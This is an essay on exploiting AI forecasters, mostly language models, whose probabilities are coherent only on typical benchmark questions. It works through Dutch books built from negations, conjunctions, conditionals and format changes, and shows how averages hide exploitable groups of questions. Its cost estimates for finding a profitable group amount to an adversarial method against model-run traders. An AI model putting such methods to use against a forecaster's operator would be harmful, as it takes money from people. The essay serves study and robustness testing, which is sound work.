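# Exploiting AI forecasters whose probabilities are consistent only on typical questions

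## Forecasts as prices, and what an adversary can choose

A probabilistic forecaster answers yes-or-no questions about uncertain events with a probability between 0 and 1. Meteorologists have done this for decades, and large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, now do it too. By 2024, several research groups had found that these models performed close to human forecasters on questions from websites such as Metaculus and Manifold Markets. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecaster as a function that takes any question from some set and returns a probability. A language model fits this definition unusually well because it will return a number for almost any question someone types in, including ones nobody has asked before.

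Researchers test AI forecasters on samples of ordinary questions, but someone with money at stake or an argument to win can ask strange ones. A model might give a sensible 55% to an election result and also give 55% to the opposite result when asked in different words in another conversation. A test that asks only the first question would miss the conflict. The problem is how much someone can gain from such a forecaster by choosing the questions.

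### From a probability to a price

Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes the usual assumption that a forecaster who gives the event probability p values this contract at p and is equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.30, a buyer pays 0.30, gains 0.70 if it rains and loses 0.30 if it stays dry. In general, if the event's true chance is t, the buyer gains t − p on average, which is zero if the forecast is correct. Traders in prediction markets make the reverse conversion, commonly reading the price of a yes-or-no contract as the market's probability for the event, as *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes.

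Philosophers have debated whether a person's beliefs match the bets that person would take. Somebody who needs one more dollar for the bus home, for example, may accept terrible odds to get it. The dispute matters less for a program, because its operator can declare its output to be a price. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) takes this approach, treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, whether or not any "true" beliefs lie behind them.

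Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, an example from Paleka and colleagues. An adversary, meaning the person or program that picks the questions and the bets, sells the forecaster one contract on each party at 0.60 and takes in 1.20. At most one of the parties can win, so the adversary pays out at most 1 and keeps at least 0.20, or the whole 1.20 if a third party wins. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the forecaster's own prices that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens. The two contracts have a total stake of 2, so the guaranteed profit is 0.10 per unit of stake. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit of stake that any combination of bets can reach.

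The adversary needs to know only that the two parties cannot both win. If the forecaster had instead given each party 40%, the adversary could buy both contracts for 0.80 and collect 1 if either party won. But the adversary would lose the 0.80 if an independent won, so these prices allow a Dutch book only if no one else can win.

### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1.

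A forecaster is calibrated over a set of questions if the events it gives probability x happen about a fraction x of the time. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of prices allows a Dutch book exactly when the prices are incoherent.

A forecaster can easily have one of these properties without another. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a climate in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Suppose the only test question is "Will it rain?" and an outsider also asks "Will it stay dry?"

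| Forecaster | "Will it rain?" | "Will it stay dry?" | Brier score on the test | Calibrated on the test | Coherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorter | 75% on odd days, 25% on even days | 35% on odd days, 85% on even days | 0.0625 | No | No |
| Averager | 50% every day | 60% every day | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Dogmatist | 90% every day | 10% every day | 0.41 | No | Yes |

The rain answers of the sorter and the averager come from Foster and Hart; the dry answers and the dogmatist extend their example. The sorter has by far the best Brier score, but it is miscalibrated, because rain falls on all of its 75% days. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. All of the sorter's error is calibration error, so anyone who knew its habits could correct it by reading 75%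 as 100%. The averager has only refinement error. Its probabilities match how often it rains, but they are useless for telling rainy days from dry ones.

Both of them are certain to lose money to an adversary who sells them the rain and dry contracts together for 1.10 and later pays out exactly 1. The dogmatist can't be exploited this way, even though it is the worst forecaster in the table. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still coherent.

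### Which questions the test asks

The averager counts as calibrated only because the test mixes odd and even days. On odd days it always rains, but the averager still answers 50%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor as calibrated under a given distribution of cases if, for each value v that it outputs, the outcomes in the cases with output v average to v. The same predictor can fail under another distribution. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much. The model's overall calibration doesn't help a doctor who sees only those patients.

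One response is multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced. It requires forecasts to be calibrated on many overlapping subgroups at once. This guarantee is much stronger, but it covers only a specified collection of subgroups, and an adversary can look outside that collection.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* lets a tester of weather forecasts pick days by almost any rule, as long as the decision to include a day uses only information available the day before. A tester who could select by outcome could keep only the dry days, and any forecaster who had given rain a chance on those days would appear miscalibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates on each day's news must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run, whichever permitted rule the tester uses. The theorem describes the forecaster's own expectations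 and doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match the actual weather. Dawid regarded the result as destructive for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster should be so confident of being calibrated.

For a language model, the relevant set is the benchmark distribution, the population of questions ("typical questions" for short) from which researchers draw a test set. It excludes many questions, often on purpose. Paleka and colleagues built their tests partly by combining pairs of questions, and they wanted to avoid unrelated pairs, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. They had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each type of check. This filter is sensible in a test of forecasting skill, but an adversary has no reason to apply it.

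Coherence results also depend on the choice of questions. Calibration error is an average, so many easy questions can hide poor calibration on a few others. But if an adversary can make a Dutch book from three of the answers, adding a thousand other questions does not remove those bets. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, their measure can therefore only stay the same or rise as the set of events grows. Finding no incoherence on a small set does not show that the forecaster is coherent on a larger one.

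In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) find that coherence is also local when a model learns from new data. They call a model coherent if its current forecast equals the average of its possible forecasts after the next observations, weighted by the probabilities it gives those observations. A model can be coherent for one history and target but not for another, and it can be incoherent even if it predicts accurately at every input.

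### The threat model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard philosophical setting as "forced betting", in which one party must post prices and the opponent then chooses the size and direction of every bet. The adversary needs to choose the direction, because if the forecaster in the election example could sell both contracts at 0.60 instead of buying them, the forecaster would make the sure profit. The stake also needs a cap, because otherwise the adversary could scale up even a tiny sure profit without limit.

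An adversary betting against a language model also writes the questions. The adversary chooses the event, which can be as obscure as they like, the wording, and the logical form. The question can ask about the event itself, its negation, its conjunction with another event, or its probability given another event. Dragonevskiy (2026) observes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that the style of a passage in a model's training text is evidence about who wrote it and what that author believed. Once the model is in use, the asker can pick any language and format for a question, and the choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. If the model still prices the same claim at 0.55 in one format and 0.45 in another, the adversary can buy at 0.45, sell at 0.55 and keep 0.10 whether or not the claim is true.

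Finally, the adversary chooses the session in which to ask each question. Andrews and Sarkar submitted each question in an independent conversation, with no access to the other questions or answers, to mimic deployments where questions come from separate users. A forecaster in this setting cannot check a new answer against its earlier ones, though its operator might be able to by keeping a record.

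The adversary does not know how events will turn out. Hájek notes that a bookmaker who did know could take money from a bettor in the circumstances that actually hold, but could not use that knowledge to create a loss in all circumstances. Inside information is a separate danger that coherent prices do not protect against.

How much these powers help an adversary depends on the forecaster's job. A bettor with incoherent prices can avoid the sure loss by refusing to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the loss arises only if the parties place and settle the bets. AI systems have begun betting real money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that users of the investing app Public can deploy agents to trade contracts on real-world events. A price quoter is more exposed than a bettor because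 it posts prices at which others may trade. If it must take either side at a single price, it is close to being forced to bet. A gap between its buying and selling prices keeps others from exploiting small inconsistencies.

An adviser makes no trades. Most language model forecasts today probably come from advisers. Andrews and Sarkar state that nobody can trade on the predictions they study, so the "profits" they report measure incoherence, not financial returns. An adversary can still gain from an adviser by influencing the person who reads the forecast.

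### Sure profit, average profit and influence

It is easy to find one kind of weakness and report it as another. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 50% probability, but adding an irrelevant, cheerful remark to the question raises its answer to 60%.

If the forecaster will trade in both conversations, the adversary buys one contract at 0.50, sells one at 0.60 and makes a sure profit of 0.10.

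If the forecaster won't trade until after the cheerful remark, the adversary can only sell, at 0.60. If the adversary is right that 50% was the better number, it earns 0.10 per bet on average, though it loses 0.40 on any bet where the event happens. This kind of profit doesn't require the forecaster to be incoherent. The dogmatist in the rain example never offers a Dutch book, but anyone who has noticed that even days are dry can sell it rain contracts at 0.90 until its money runs out. Average losses can also be far worse than sure ones. Hájek remarks that a certain loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

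If the forecaster only gives advice, the adversary has no bet to win but has still moved the forecast in the desired direction, and a reader who trusts it now believes 60%. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, show this kind of influence in a related setting, where language models set the prices of goods in simulated markets. The models changed their prices in response to the formatting of market data, the order of competitors or added commentary, even though the numbers stayed the same. These shifts altered firms' profits and consumers' surplus, although nobody bet against the models.

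A sure profit is the strongest of these results because it implies an average profit under any view of the world. It also requires the most access, since the adversary needs several related prices that are all open for trading. To gain influence, the adversary needs only one answer and someone who acts on it.

Benchmarks mostly report Brier scores and calibration, which are averages over questions the adversary did not choose. Does good behaviour on those typical questions protect a forecaster, or the people who rely on it, against questions chosen to make it fail?

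## How a Dutch book is built from negations, conjunctions and conditionals

A Dutch book combines several of the forecaster's prices with a logical fact about the events, such as the fact in the election example that two parties cannot both win. In 1926, Frank Ramsey noted that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke the laws of probability, though he mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Working independently, de Finetti (1937) set out in *La prévision* the theorem on exactly which prices allow such a book.

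### Which prices allow a sure profit

Suppose the forecaster has priced a finite list of events, and the adversary knows how they are logically related. The adversary first lists all the logically possible combinations of outcomes, which Andrews and Sarkar call atoms. "Rain" and "no rain" have two atoms. A, B and "A and B" have four: both A and B happen, only A, only B, or neither. In each atom, every contract pays either 1 or 0, so the atom can be written as a row of ones and zeros. If only A happens, for example, the contracts on A, B and "A and B" pay (1, 0, 0).

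De Finetti's theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), is that the prices avoid a sure loss exactly when some probability distribution over the atoms could have produced them. The proof is easiest to see geometrically. The forecaster's prices are a point in space, with one coordinate per event. A probability distribution gives each atom a weight, and the price it implies for an event is the total weight of the atoms in which that event happens. The coherent points are therefore the weighted averages of the atoms' rows, and they fill a shape with the atoms at its corners.

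The coherent prices for "rain" and "no rain" form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For A, B and "A and B", they form a tetrahedron inside the unit cube. The tetrahedron takes up a sixth of the cube, so three prices picked uniformly at random have a one in six chance of being coherent.

If the prices lie inside the shape, no Dutch book exists. Under the weights that produce the prices, each contract costs exactly its average payout over the atoms. The adversary's average profit is therefore zero for any combination of bets, so it cannot be positive in every atom.

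If the prices lie outside the shape, a Dutch book exists. The shape is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a flat surface can separate it from any point outside it. Consider an arrow at right angles to that surface, pointing from the prices towards the shape. Its coordinates are the adversary's stakes, where a positive number means buying a contract and a negative number means selling it. Every corner of the shape lies further along the arrow than the prices do. That extra distance, multiplied by the arrow's length, is the profit in the corresponding atom, so the adversary profits in every atom. For example, prices of 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for no rain lie above the segment, so the arrow points down and to the left and the adversary sells both contracts.

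The first half of this proof, that coherent prices are safe, is the converse Dutch book theorem. Kemeny proved in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) that the probability axioms are necessary and sufficient for fair betting prices, and Sherman Lehman reached a similar result independently. Hájek complains that presentations of the argument often leave the converse out. Without it, people who obey the axioms might be just as open to a sure loss as people who break them.

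The converse implies that once a list of prices passes the test, no combination of bets on that list can guarantee a profit, so the adversary has to ask new questions. The theorem assumes that all the bets take place at one moment. Sure losses can also arise from the way a forecaster changes its prices over time, but showing this requires a separate argument.

### How large the profit is

Prices of 0.5000 and 0.5001 for an event and its negation are incoherent, but hardly worth anyone's trouble. To measure the profit, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the forecaster's price for event i and bᵢ the adversary's stake on it, negative for a sale. Andrews and Sarkar define the guaranteed profit as

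max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the adversary's profit in atom j. The minimum is the profit in the worst atom, and the maximum is over all ways to divide a total stake of 1 among the contracts. The adversary can always stake nothing, so the result is never below zero. Computing it means finding the largest t such that the profit is at least t in every atom. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

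Andrews notes that the computing time grows only polynomially with the numbers of events and atoms, but the number of atoms can itself grow quickly. Andrews and Sarkar sort a stock's daily return into four ranges, which gives 256 atoms over four days. Twenty logically unrelated yes-or-no questions give more than a million atoms. An adversary can often avoid this growth by working with three or four closely related questions at a time, but may then miss a Dutch book that needs more questions.

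The guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecaster's prices are from coherence. The distance between these prices and a coherent set of prices is the largest difference on any one event. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit equals the distance to the closest coherent set.

If a coherent set of prices lies within 0.02 of the forecaster's on every event, a total stake of 1 can guarantee a profit of at most 0.02. This is because no combination of bets wins in every atom at the coherent prices, and trading at the forecaster's prices improves the terms by at most 0.02 per unit of stake.

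A game between the adversary and an opponent shows why the adversary can reach that figure. The adversary chooses the stakes, and the opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms to keep the adversary's expected profit low. The expected profit is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem it does not matter who moves first. If the opponent moves first, the adversary's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between the opponent's probability and the forecaster's price, which earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that minimum is the distance to the nearest coherent prices.

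In tests by Andrews and Sarkar, language models forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations of its previous 60 daily returns. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add to only 0.7833.

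The adversary buys a third of a contract on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722, keeping the difference of 0.0111 wherever the return lands. If it lands in either narrow range, the adversary collects a third on that range's contract and pays out a third on the wide one. If it lands outside both, none of the contracts pays.

The distance calculation gives the same answer. Raising both narrow prices by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and the first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding. A smaller adjustment to each price would not close the 0.0334 gap between the wide price and the sum of the narrow ones.

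Rounding can also make prices incoherent. The models reported probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding moved each price by at most 0.00005 and could create at most that much guaranteed profit per unit of stake. A forecaster that answers in whole percentages can lose up to 0.005 per unit of stake from rounding alone.

### Negations and conjunctions

The simplest Dutch book needs only an event and its negation. If the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6, the adversary sells half a contract on each, takes in 0.55 and pays out 0.50. The sure profit is 0.05 per unit of stake, and the nearest coherent prices are 0.45 and 0.55. In general, the profit is half the distance between the sum of the two prices and 1. If the sum is below 1, the adversary buys both contracts instead of selling them.

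*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) proves that a language model, as a probability distribution over strings of text, cannot respect negation. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add to 1, but they add to less than 1 if any other string has a positive probability. Similarly, every logical truth should have probability 1, but logical truths are separate strings that must share a total of 1.

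Asher and Bhar connect this result to Ramsey and de Finetti and conclude that language models will place pathological bets. The conclusion doesn't follow for forecasts that a model states as numbers, because the probability that a model will write "It will rain" only describes its choice of words. The same model can still answer 55% when asked about rain and 45% when asked about no rain. But the proof does mean that any coherence in stated forecasts must come from something other than the distribution over text.

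The prices of A and B set an upper and a lower limit on the price of "A and B". The upper limit is the smaller of the two prices, because "A and B" can't happen unless each of them does. Suppose the forecaster gives A 0.30 and "A and B" 0.45. The adversary buys half a contract on A for 0.15 and sells half a contract on "A and B" for 0.225. If both events happen, the payouts cancel. If only A happens, the adversary collects an extra 0.50, and if A doesn't happen, neither contract pays. The adversary therefore makes at least 0.075 per unit of stake.

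The lower limit on the price of "A and B" is the sum of the prices of A and B minus 1, or zero if that is negative. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has one of 0.7, "A and B" must have a probability of at least 0.5, because the two probabilities add up to 1.5 and the probability that at least one event happens can't exceed 1. Suppose the forecaster gives "A and B" only 0.35. The adversary sells one contract on A and one on B, buys one on "A and B", and takes in a net 1.15. If both events happen, the adversary pays out 2 and collects 1. If only one happens, the adversary pays out 1, and if neither happens, it pays nothing. The adversary is therefore sure of at least 0.15 on a total stake of 3, or 0.05 per unit.

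With A at 0.8 and B at 0.7, any price for the conjunction from 0.5 to 0.7 is coherent. If the two events are independent, the right answer is 0.56. A forecaster that answers 0.68 has then made a serious mistake, but these three prices don't allow a Dutch book. To build one, the adversary must also ask how likely B is if A happens.

### Conditionals and the called-off bet

De Finetti treated a conditional probability as the price of a called-off bet. The buyer of a bet on B given A pays q. If A happens, the bet pays 1 if B also happens and nothing otherwise. If A doesn't happen, the seller refunds q. A forecaster that gives B a probability of 0.6 given A would buy or sell this bet at 0.6.

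Suppose the forecaster also gives A a probability of 0.5 and "A and B" a probability of 0.2. None of these numbers looks odd by itself, and 0.2 is well within the limits for a conjunction. But if A happens half the time, and B follows 60% of the time when it does, then both should happen 30% of the time. The adversary makes three trades:

| Trade | A and B both happen | A happens without B | A does not happen |
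| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 1 contract on "A and B" at 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sell 1 called-off bet on B given A at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Sell 0.6 of a contract on A at 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The 0.6 in the last trade comes from how a called-off bet works. Buying one contract on "A and B" and selling q contracts on A gives the same payouts as buying the called-off bet at price q. If A happens, both positions pay 1 − q if B happens and −q if it doesn't. If A fails, both pay nothing. The called-off bet costs nothing to set up, so the first position should cost nothing either, which is only true if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), the usual formula for conditional probability. At the forecaster's prices the position costs 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.50 = −0.10, so the forecaster pays the adversary 0.10 to take it. If the conjunction were too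 expensive, say 0.40, the adversary would reverse all three trades and again make 0.10.

Hájek describes a version that uses a bet on the negation of the condition instead of a bet on the condition. The two are interchangeable if the forecaster's prices are coherent, but if they aren't, the adversary can choose whichever is more profitable. For example, if "not A" is on offer at 0.40, buying 0.6 of a contract on it instead of selling 0.6 of a contract on A raises the sure profit from 0.10 to 0.16.

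The three trades in the table have a total stake of 2.6, so the profit of 0.10 is about 0.038 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar's program covers only plain events, but called-off bets are easy to add. Because the forecaster refunds these bets when the condition is false, an error in a conditional probability counts only in proportion to the probability of the condition, which matters for unusual questions.

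Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.01, "A and B" a probability of 0.001, and B given A a probability of 0.90. The first two prices imply that the conditional should be 0.10, so the forecaster's price is nine times too high. Yet trading against all three prices guarantees a profit of less than 0.003 per unit of stake. The guaranteed profit can therefore be small even when the conditional forecasts are useless to anyone who needs to know what would happen after a rare event.

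### A market maker with moving prices

Andrews and Sarkar's measure depends on a cap on the total stake. Paleka and colleagues avoid the cap by treating the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, an automatic trader that always quotes a price and changes it with each trade. Each purchase an adversary makes raises the price of the next, until buying more is no longer profitable.

A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives w × log(p′/p) if the event happens and w × log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a payment to the market maker. The number w sets the scale of the market, and Paleka and colleagues set it to one dollar. If the price starts at 0.5, the market maker can lose at most w × log 2, or about 69 cents, which happens when a trader moves the price to 0 or 1 and turns out to be right.

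Take the forecaster with 0.5 for A and 0.6 for "not A" again. The adversary moves the first price down to about 0.4495 and the second down to about 0.5505. If A happens, the adversary loses about 0.1065 on the first market and gains about 0.1166 on the second. If A doesn't happen, the first market brings a gain and the second a smaller loss, and the total is the same 0.010. For prices a and b of an event and its negation, Paleka and colleagues derive a general formula for this sure profit:

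V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Three pairs of prices show how it differs from the profit per unit of stake:

| Price of A | Price of "not A" | Profit per unit of stake | Profit from the logarithmic market maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

In the first two rows, making the discrepancy ten times as large multiplies the profit per unit of stake by ten, but multiplies the profit from the market maker by about a hundred. Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that tolerates noise, because an election model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless. The last two rows have the same profit per unit of stake, but the market maker loses almost six times as much in the last one. Its loss is logarithmic and so depends on the ratio between prices, and in that row the adversary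 can more than triple the price of "not A", from 0.01 to about 0.034. A forecaster that gave both A and "not A" a probability of 1 would lose an unlimited amount.

Either measure can be used. Profit per unit of stake is easier to relate to ordinary bets at fixed prices, and it treats an error of five percentage points the same anywhere on the probability scale. The logarithmic measure is better at detecting contradictions about rare events, although a conditional bet still contributes nothing when its condition fails.

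In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) shows that the logarithmic rule is the only rule of its kind under which a bet on B given A leaves the probability of A unchanged. For example, someone who knows how a drought would affect wheat prices, but not whether one is coming, can trade on that knowledge without changing the forecast of drought.

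This works when one market maker handles all the related questions together. Paleka and colleagues' imaginary market maker trades on each question separately, so its prices may be inconsistent with each other. Even in a combined market, errors in calculating probabilities can turn the market maker into a money pump, a trader from whom others can take money repeatedly. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) discusses how to prevent this.

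### Objections and replies

Philosophers have usually used the Dutch book theorem to argue that a person with incoherent beliefs is irrational. Most critics of this argument accept the theorem, which shows that incoherent prices can be made to lose money, but deny that irrationality follows from it. Several of their objections no longer apply when the forecaster is a program that must trade at the probabilities it gives, while others become practical problems.

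According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden pointed out that treating a probability as a fair price already assumes part of what the Dutch book argument is meant to prove, that the probabilities of A and "not A" add to 1. Suppose someone gives A 0.5 and "not A" 0.6 and uses both numbers to evaluate a bet. Buying A at 0.50 would win 0.50 with a weight of 0.5 and lose 0.50 with a weight of 0.6, so the bet looks bad. The bet on A looks fair at 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455, and the bet on "not A" looks fair at 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. These prices add to 1, so the Dutch book disappears. A program that posts its raw answer to each question lacks this defence because it sets each price without using its other answer.

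A conditional probability can also reasonably differ from the price of the matching called-off bet. In an example Hájek adapts from Howson, you may think it unlikely that you would ever know if the CIA were spying on you. But the matching called-off bet is worth a lot, because by the time you find out that the condition holds, you know about the spying. This objection is serious for a program that quotes prices. Suppose someone asks it for the probability that a company's secret data breach will become public, given that there was one, and it answers 10%. That may be a sensible forecast, but it is the wrong price for a bet that goes ahead only when someone discloses a breach, because an adversary can buy the bet at 0.10 and either get a refund or win 0.90.

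Critics also object that most people never meet a cunning bettor and could refuse to bet if they did. Skyrms replies in *Coherence* that such objections apply to the story about the bettor and don't affect the logic behind it. For him, as for Ramsey, the bets reveal that the person is inconsistent, valuing the same thing differently depending on how it is described. In the stock example, contracts on the two narrow ranges together pay exactly what a contract on the wide range pays, but the model valued the pair at 0.7833 and the single contract at 0.8167. Skyrms's reply matters for advisers because people who rely on them may make different decisions depending on which version of a question they ask.

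Incoherence could even guarantee a person a gain if other people took the wrong side of the bets. Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book". But an opponent trying to make money would offer one only by mistake.

A more substantial defence is to refuse a package of bets even if each is acceptable alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might accept either of two bets costing two dollars each, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. Taking one bet can also change the prospects of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour could make him lose a bet on her mood.

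David Christensen replied by restricting the argument to "simple agents" who value only money and value each extra dollar equally. The encyclopedia's entry objects that this shows a fault in the combination of their beliefs and preferences, not in the beliefs alone. That objection matters little for a trading program, which loses the money either way. A program with a large account and small stakes is close to a simple agent. If the bets arrive in separate conversations, the program may also be unable to refuse the package, because it sees only single bets that look fair.

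The timing of payments can protect a forecaster even if it accepts every bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a seller receives money at the start and may have to pay later, while a buyer pays at the start and has to wait. Suppose the forecaster prices an event and its negation at 0.45 each, and both contracts settle in four years. The adversary pays 0.90 now and collects 1 at settlement, a return of about 2.7% a year. If a savings account pays 3%, the adversary would earn more by leaving the money there. The forecaster's prices are still incoherent, but they would be worth exploiting only if the contradiction were larger or the contracts settled sooner.

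Mathematical questions are harder for the program. A person who can't calculate whether a certain enormous number is prime may sensibly answer 50%. But the answer is already fixed, so any price other than 0 or 1 allows a sure profit. The philosophical objection is that reasonable people shouldn't have to be certain about mathematics they haven't worked out. That is a good defence of the person's rationality, but it doesn't stop a program from losing money to an adversary with a faster computer. Andrews mentions a more realistic standard from Garrabrant and colleagues, who require only that no computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits against the forecaster's prices for logical statements, so the forecaster can still lose some money.

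Finally, coherent probabilities can be badly wrong, like the dogmatist's rain forecasts. Removing an incoherence does guarantee a small improvement in accuracy. When the adversary moved the prices of A and "not A" from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.4495 and 0.5505, the prices' logarithmic accuracy score improved by 0.010 whether or not A happened, which equalled the adversary's sure profit. But an adversary who knows that A's true chance is 95% can still buy A at the corrected price and gain about 0.50 per contract on average, roughly as much as before the correction.

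## Why a good benchmark score does not rule out exploitation

An adversary sees the forecaster's prices before betting, so they can ask about many groups of related events, ignore groups with coherent prices, and put their whole stake on the least coherent group they find. Their profit depends on how incoherent that group is. A benchmark score is an average, so it only loosely limits how incoherent the worst group can be.

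### What an average allows

Suppose a test finds a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit of stake. Up to 2% of the groups of questions tested could still have a guaranteed profit of 0.1, fifty times the mean. The guaranteed profit on a group is never negative, so no group can cancel out another. If more than 2% of the groups had a profit of 0.1 or above, those groups alone would push the mean over 0.002.

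Andrews and Sarkar measured almost exactly this mean, 0.002067, for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On each of 100 occasions, they asked it 14 questions about a stock's next daily return. The profit stayed below 0.001 on 52 occasions but reached 0.005 on 15, including six on which it reached 0.01. Those 15 must account for at least half of the total profit. The mean alone is compatible with up to 20 occasions on which the profit reached 0.01.

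Suppose that 0.5% of question groups allow a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per dollar bet. They add only 0.0005 to the mean profit, but an adversary who tries groups at random finds one after 200 groups on average. If each answer costs a cent and each group has four questions, the search costs about $8. An operator who accepts $1,000 of bets on that group then loses $100.

If one group of questions in 200 fails a consistency check, a tester who draws 200 groups at random has a 37% chance of missing all of the failures. Paleka and colleagues used 500 groups for each type of check with most of their models, and a test of that size would still miss all of them 8% of the time. If 500 random groups turn up no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of groups fail. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million fail would take about three million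 groups.

A good Brier score is even weaker evidence. A forecaster whose score is only 0.001 worse than that of someone who knows the true probabilities could be wrong by 0.1 on one question in ten, or by 0.3 on one in ninety. Accuracy on every question in a group protects a forecaster, because prices close to the true probabilities are also close to coherent. But a benchmark gives only the average error, and it may contain just one question from the group that the adversary uses.

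All of these limits apply only when the adversary draws questions from the same population as the tester. If one type of question makes up a tenth of the test, the mean profit on that type could be as high as 0.02, ten times the overall mean. If it makes up a thousandth, the limit is 2, which is useless because the guaranteed profit can't exceed 1. For questions outside the benchmark distribution, the benchmark average puts no limit on the profit. Dragonevskiy, for example, measured a median profit of 0.0001 in one model when all the related questions had the same format, yet 13% of propositions gave a profit above 0.25 when a Russian format was set against an English one.

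### The forecaster that always answers 50%

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is calibrated on any benchmark where half the questions resolve to "yes". It also passes the negation check, because its probabilities for a question and its negation add to 1, and the paraphrase check, because it gives every wording the same answer.

An adversary can still make a Dutch book by asking for the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of "A and B". The first two answers imply that the third should be 0.25, so the forecaster's 0.50 is too high. The adversary sells the conjunction and buys the other two:

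| Trade | A and B both happen | A happens without B | A does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell 1 contract on "A and B" at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buy 1 called-off bet on B given A at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Buy 0.5 of a contract on A at 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The total stake is 2.5, so the sure profit of 0.25 is 0.10 per unit.

This forecaster can look good even on a fairly broad set of checks. Of the ten that Paleka and colleagues define, it passes seven, including the upper and lower limits on a conjunction. It fails the two that multiply conditional probabilities and the one that requires the probability of "A or B" to equal that of A plus that of "B but not A". It gives "A or B" a probability of 0.5, but its probabilities for A and "B but not A" add up to 1.

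Dragonevskiy describes a constant answer of 0.5 as coherent. This is true for an event and its negation, for two wordings of one question, and for A, B and "A and B", but not when the adversary adds the conditional or asks about more than two rivals. If four candidates are competing for one post, the adversary sells a contract on each at 0.50, takes in 2.00 and pays out at most 1.00. The profit is at least 0.25 per unit of stake, without any conditional bets.

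This forecaster is easy to recognize as a bad one, because its Brier score is 0.25, which someone who knows nothing could match. But a forecaster with an excellent score can have the same fault. Suppose a forecaster gives the best possible answer to every question about a single event and 50% to every conjunction. No forecaster can expect to beat it on a benchmark of single events. Yet if it correctly gives A a probability of 0.10, its price for "A and B" is 0.40 above the upper limit, and the adversary is sure of a profit of 0.20 per unit of stake.

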